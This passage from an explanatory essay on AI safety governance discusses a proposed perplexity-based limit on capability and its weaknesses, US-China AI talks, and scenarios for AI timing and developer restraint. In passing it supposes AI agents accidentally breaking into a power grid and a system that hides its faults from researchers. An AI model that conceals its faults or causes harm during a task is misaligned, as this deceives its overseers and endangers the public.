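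The measure also has technical problems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores aren't directly comparable. The first objection matters less for limiting capability than it would for certifying quality. The second is serious because OpenAI's test data come from its own private code.

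According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki admits a weakness that seems worse. Letting a model reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could obey the limit and still build a more dangerous system. Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but one close to the limit would benefit from making its model look less capable than it is. Pachocki does say that the limits should also use other measurements. As of 23 November, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) had found no public response from other developers.

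The dialogue between the United States and China has government backing but would not limit any developer's training. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep discussing risks. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

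Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That rule would be useful for armies, but it doesn't cover a company's research model. The channel between the two governments could still help if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, because a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

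### Near or far, restrained or not

Timing and restraint are connected, so multiplying separate estimates of them gives the wrong probability for a combined outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. They think the chance of adequate restraint is 40% if it does and 80% if it arrives later, which averages to 60%. The chance that AI arrives within ten years and developers don't hold back adequately is then 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%. Treating timing and restraint as independent would give 0.50 × 0.40, or only 20%.

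If human-level AI is far off and developers hold back, the main danger is that people will go without useful technology for little gain in safety. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long delay to medical AI could cause many families the same kind of loss. Years of precautions before the danger appears could also make the public less willing to accept them once it does.

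If human-level AI is far off and no developer holds back unsafe systems, complacency is the greatest risk. Developers may correct many ordinary faults in the meantime, as LeCun expects, but the number of groups able to build a dangerous system will probably grow. An agreement that five companies could have made in 2026 might then require dozens of companies and governments.

If human-level AI is near and developers hold back, their restraint may be too narrow or too short. They could pause public releases but keep running models internally, or a few companies could stop while others caught up. Even a worldwide halt would do little good if developers resumed before researchers could detect a system that hides its faults.

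If human-level AI is near and developers don't hold back unsafe systems, a company may release a catastrophically dangerous system, or use it internally, before anyone has learned to recognize the danger. Courts and regulators would have little time to intervene, and the first serious accident might be irreversible.
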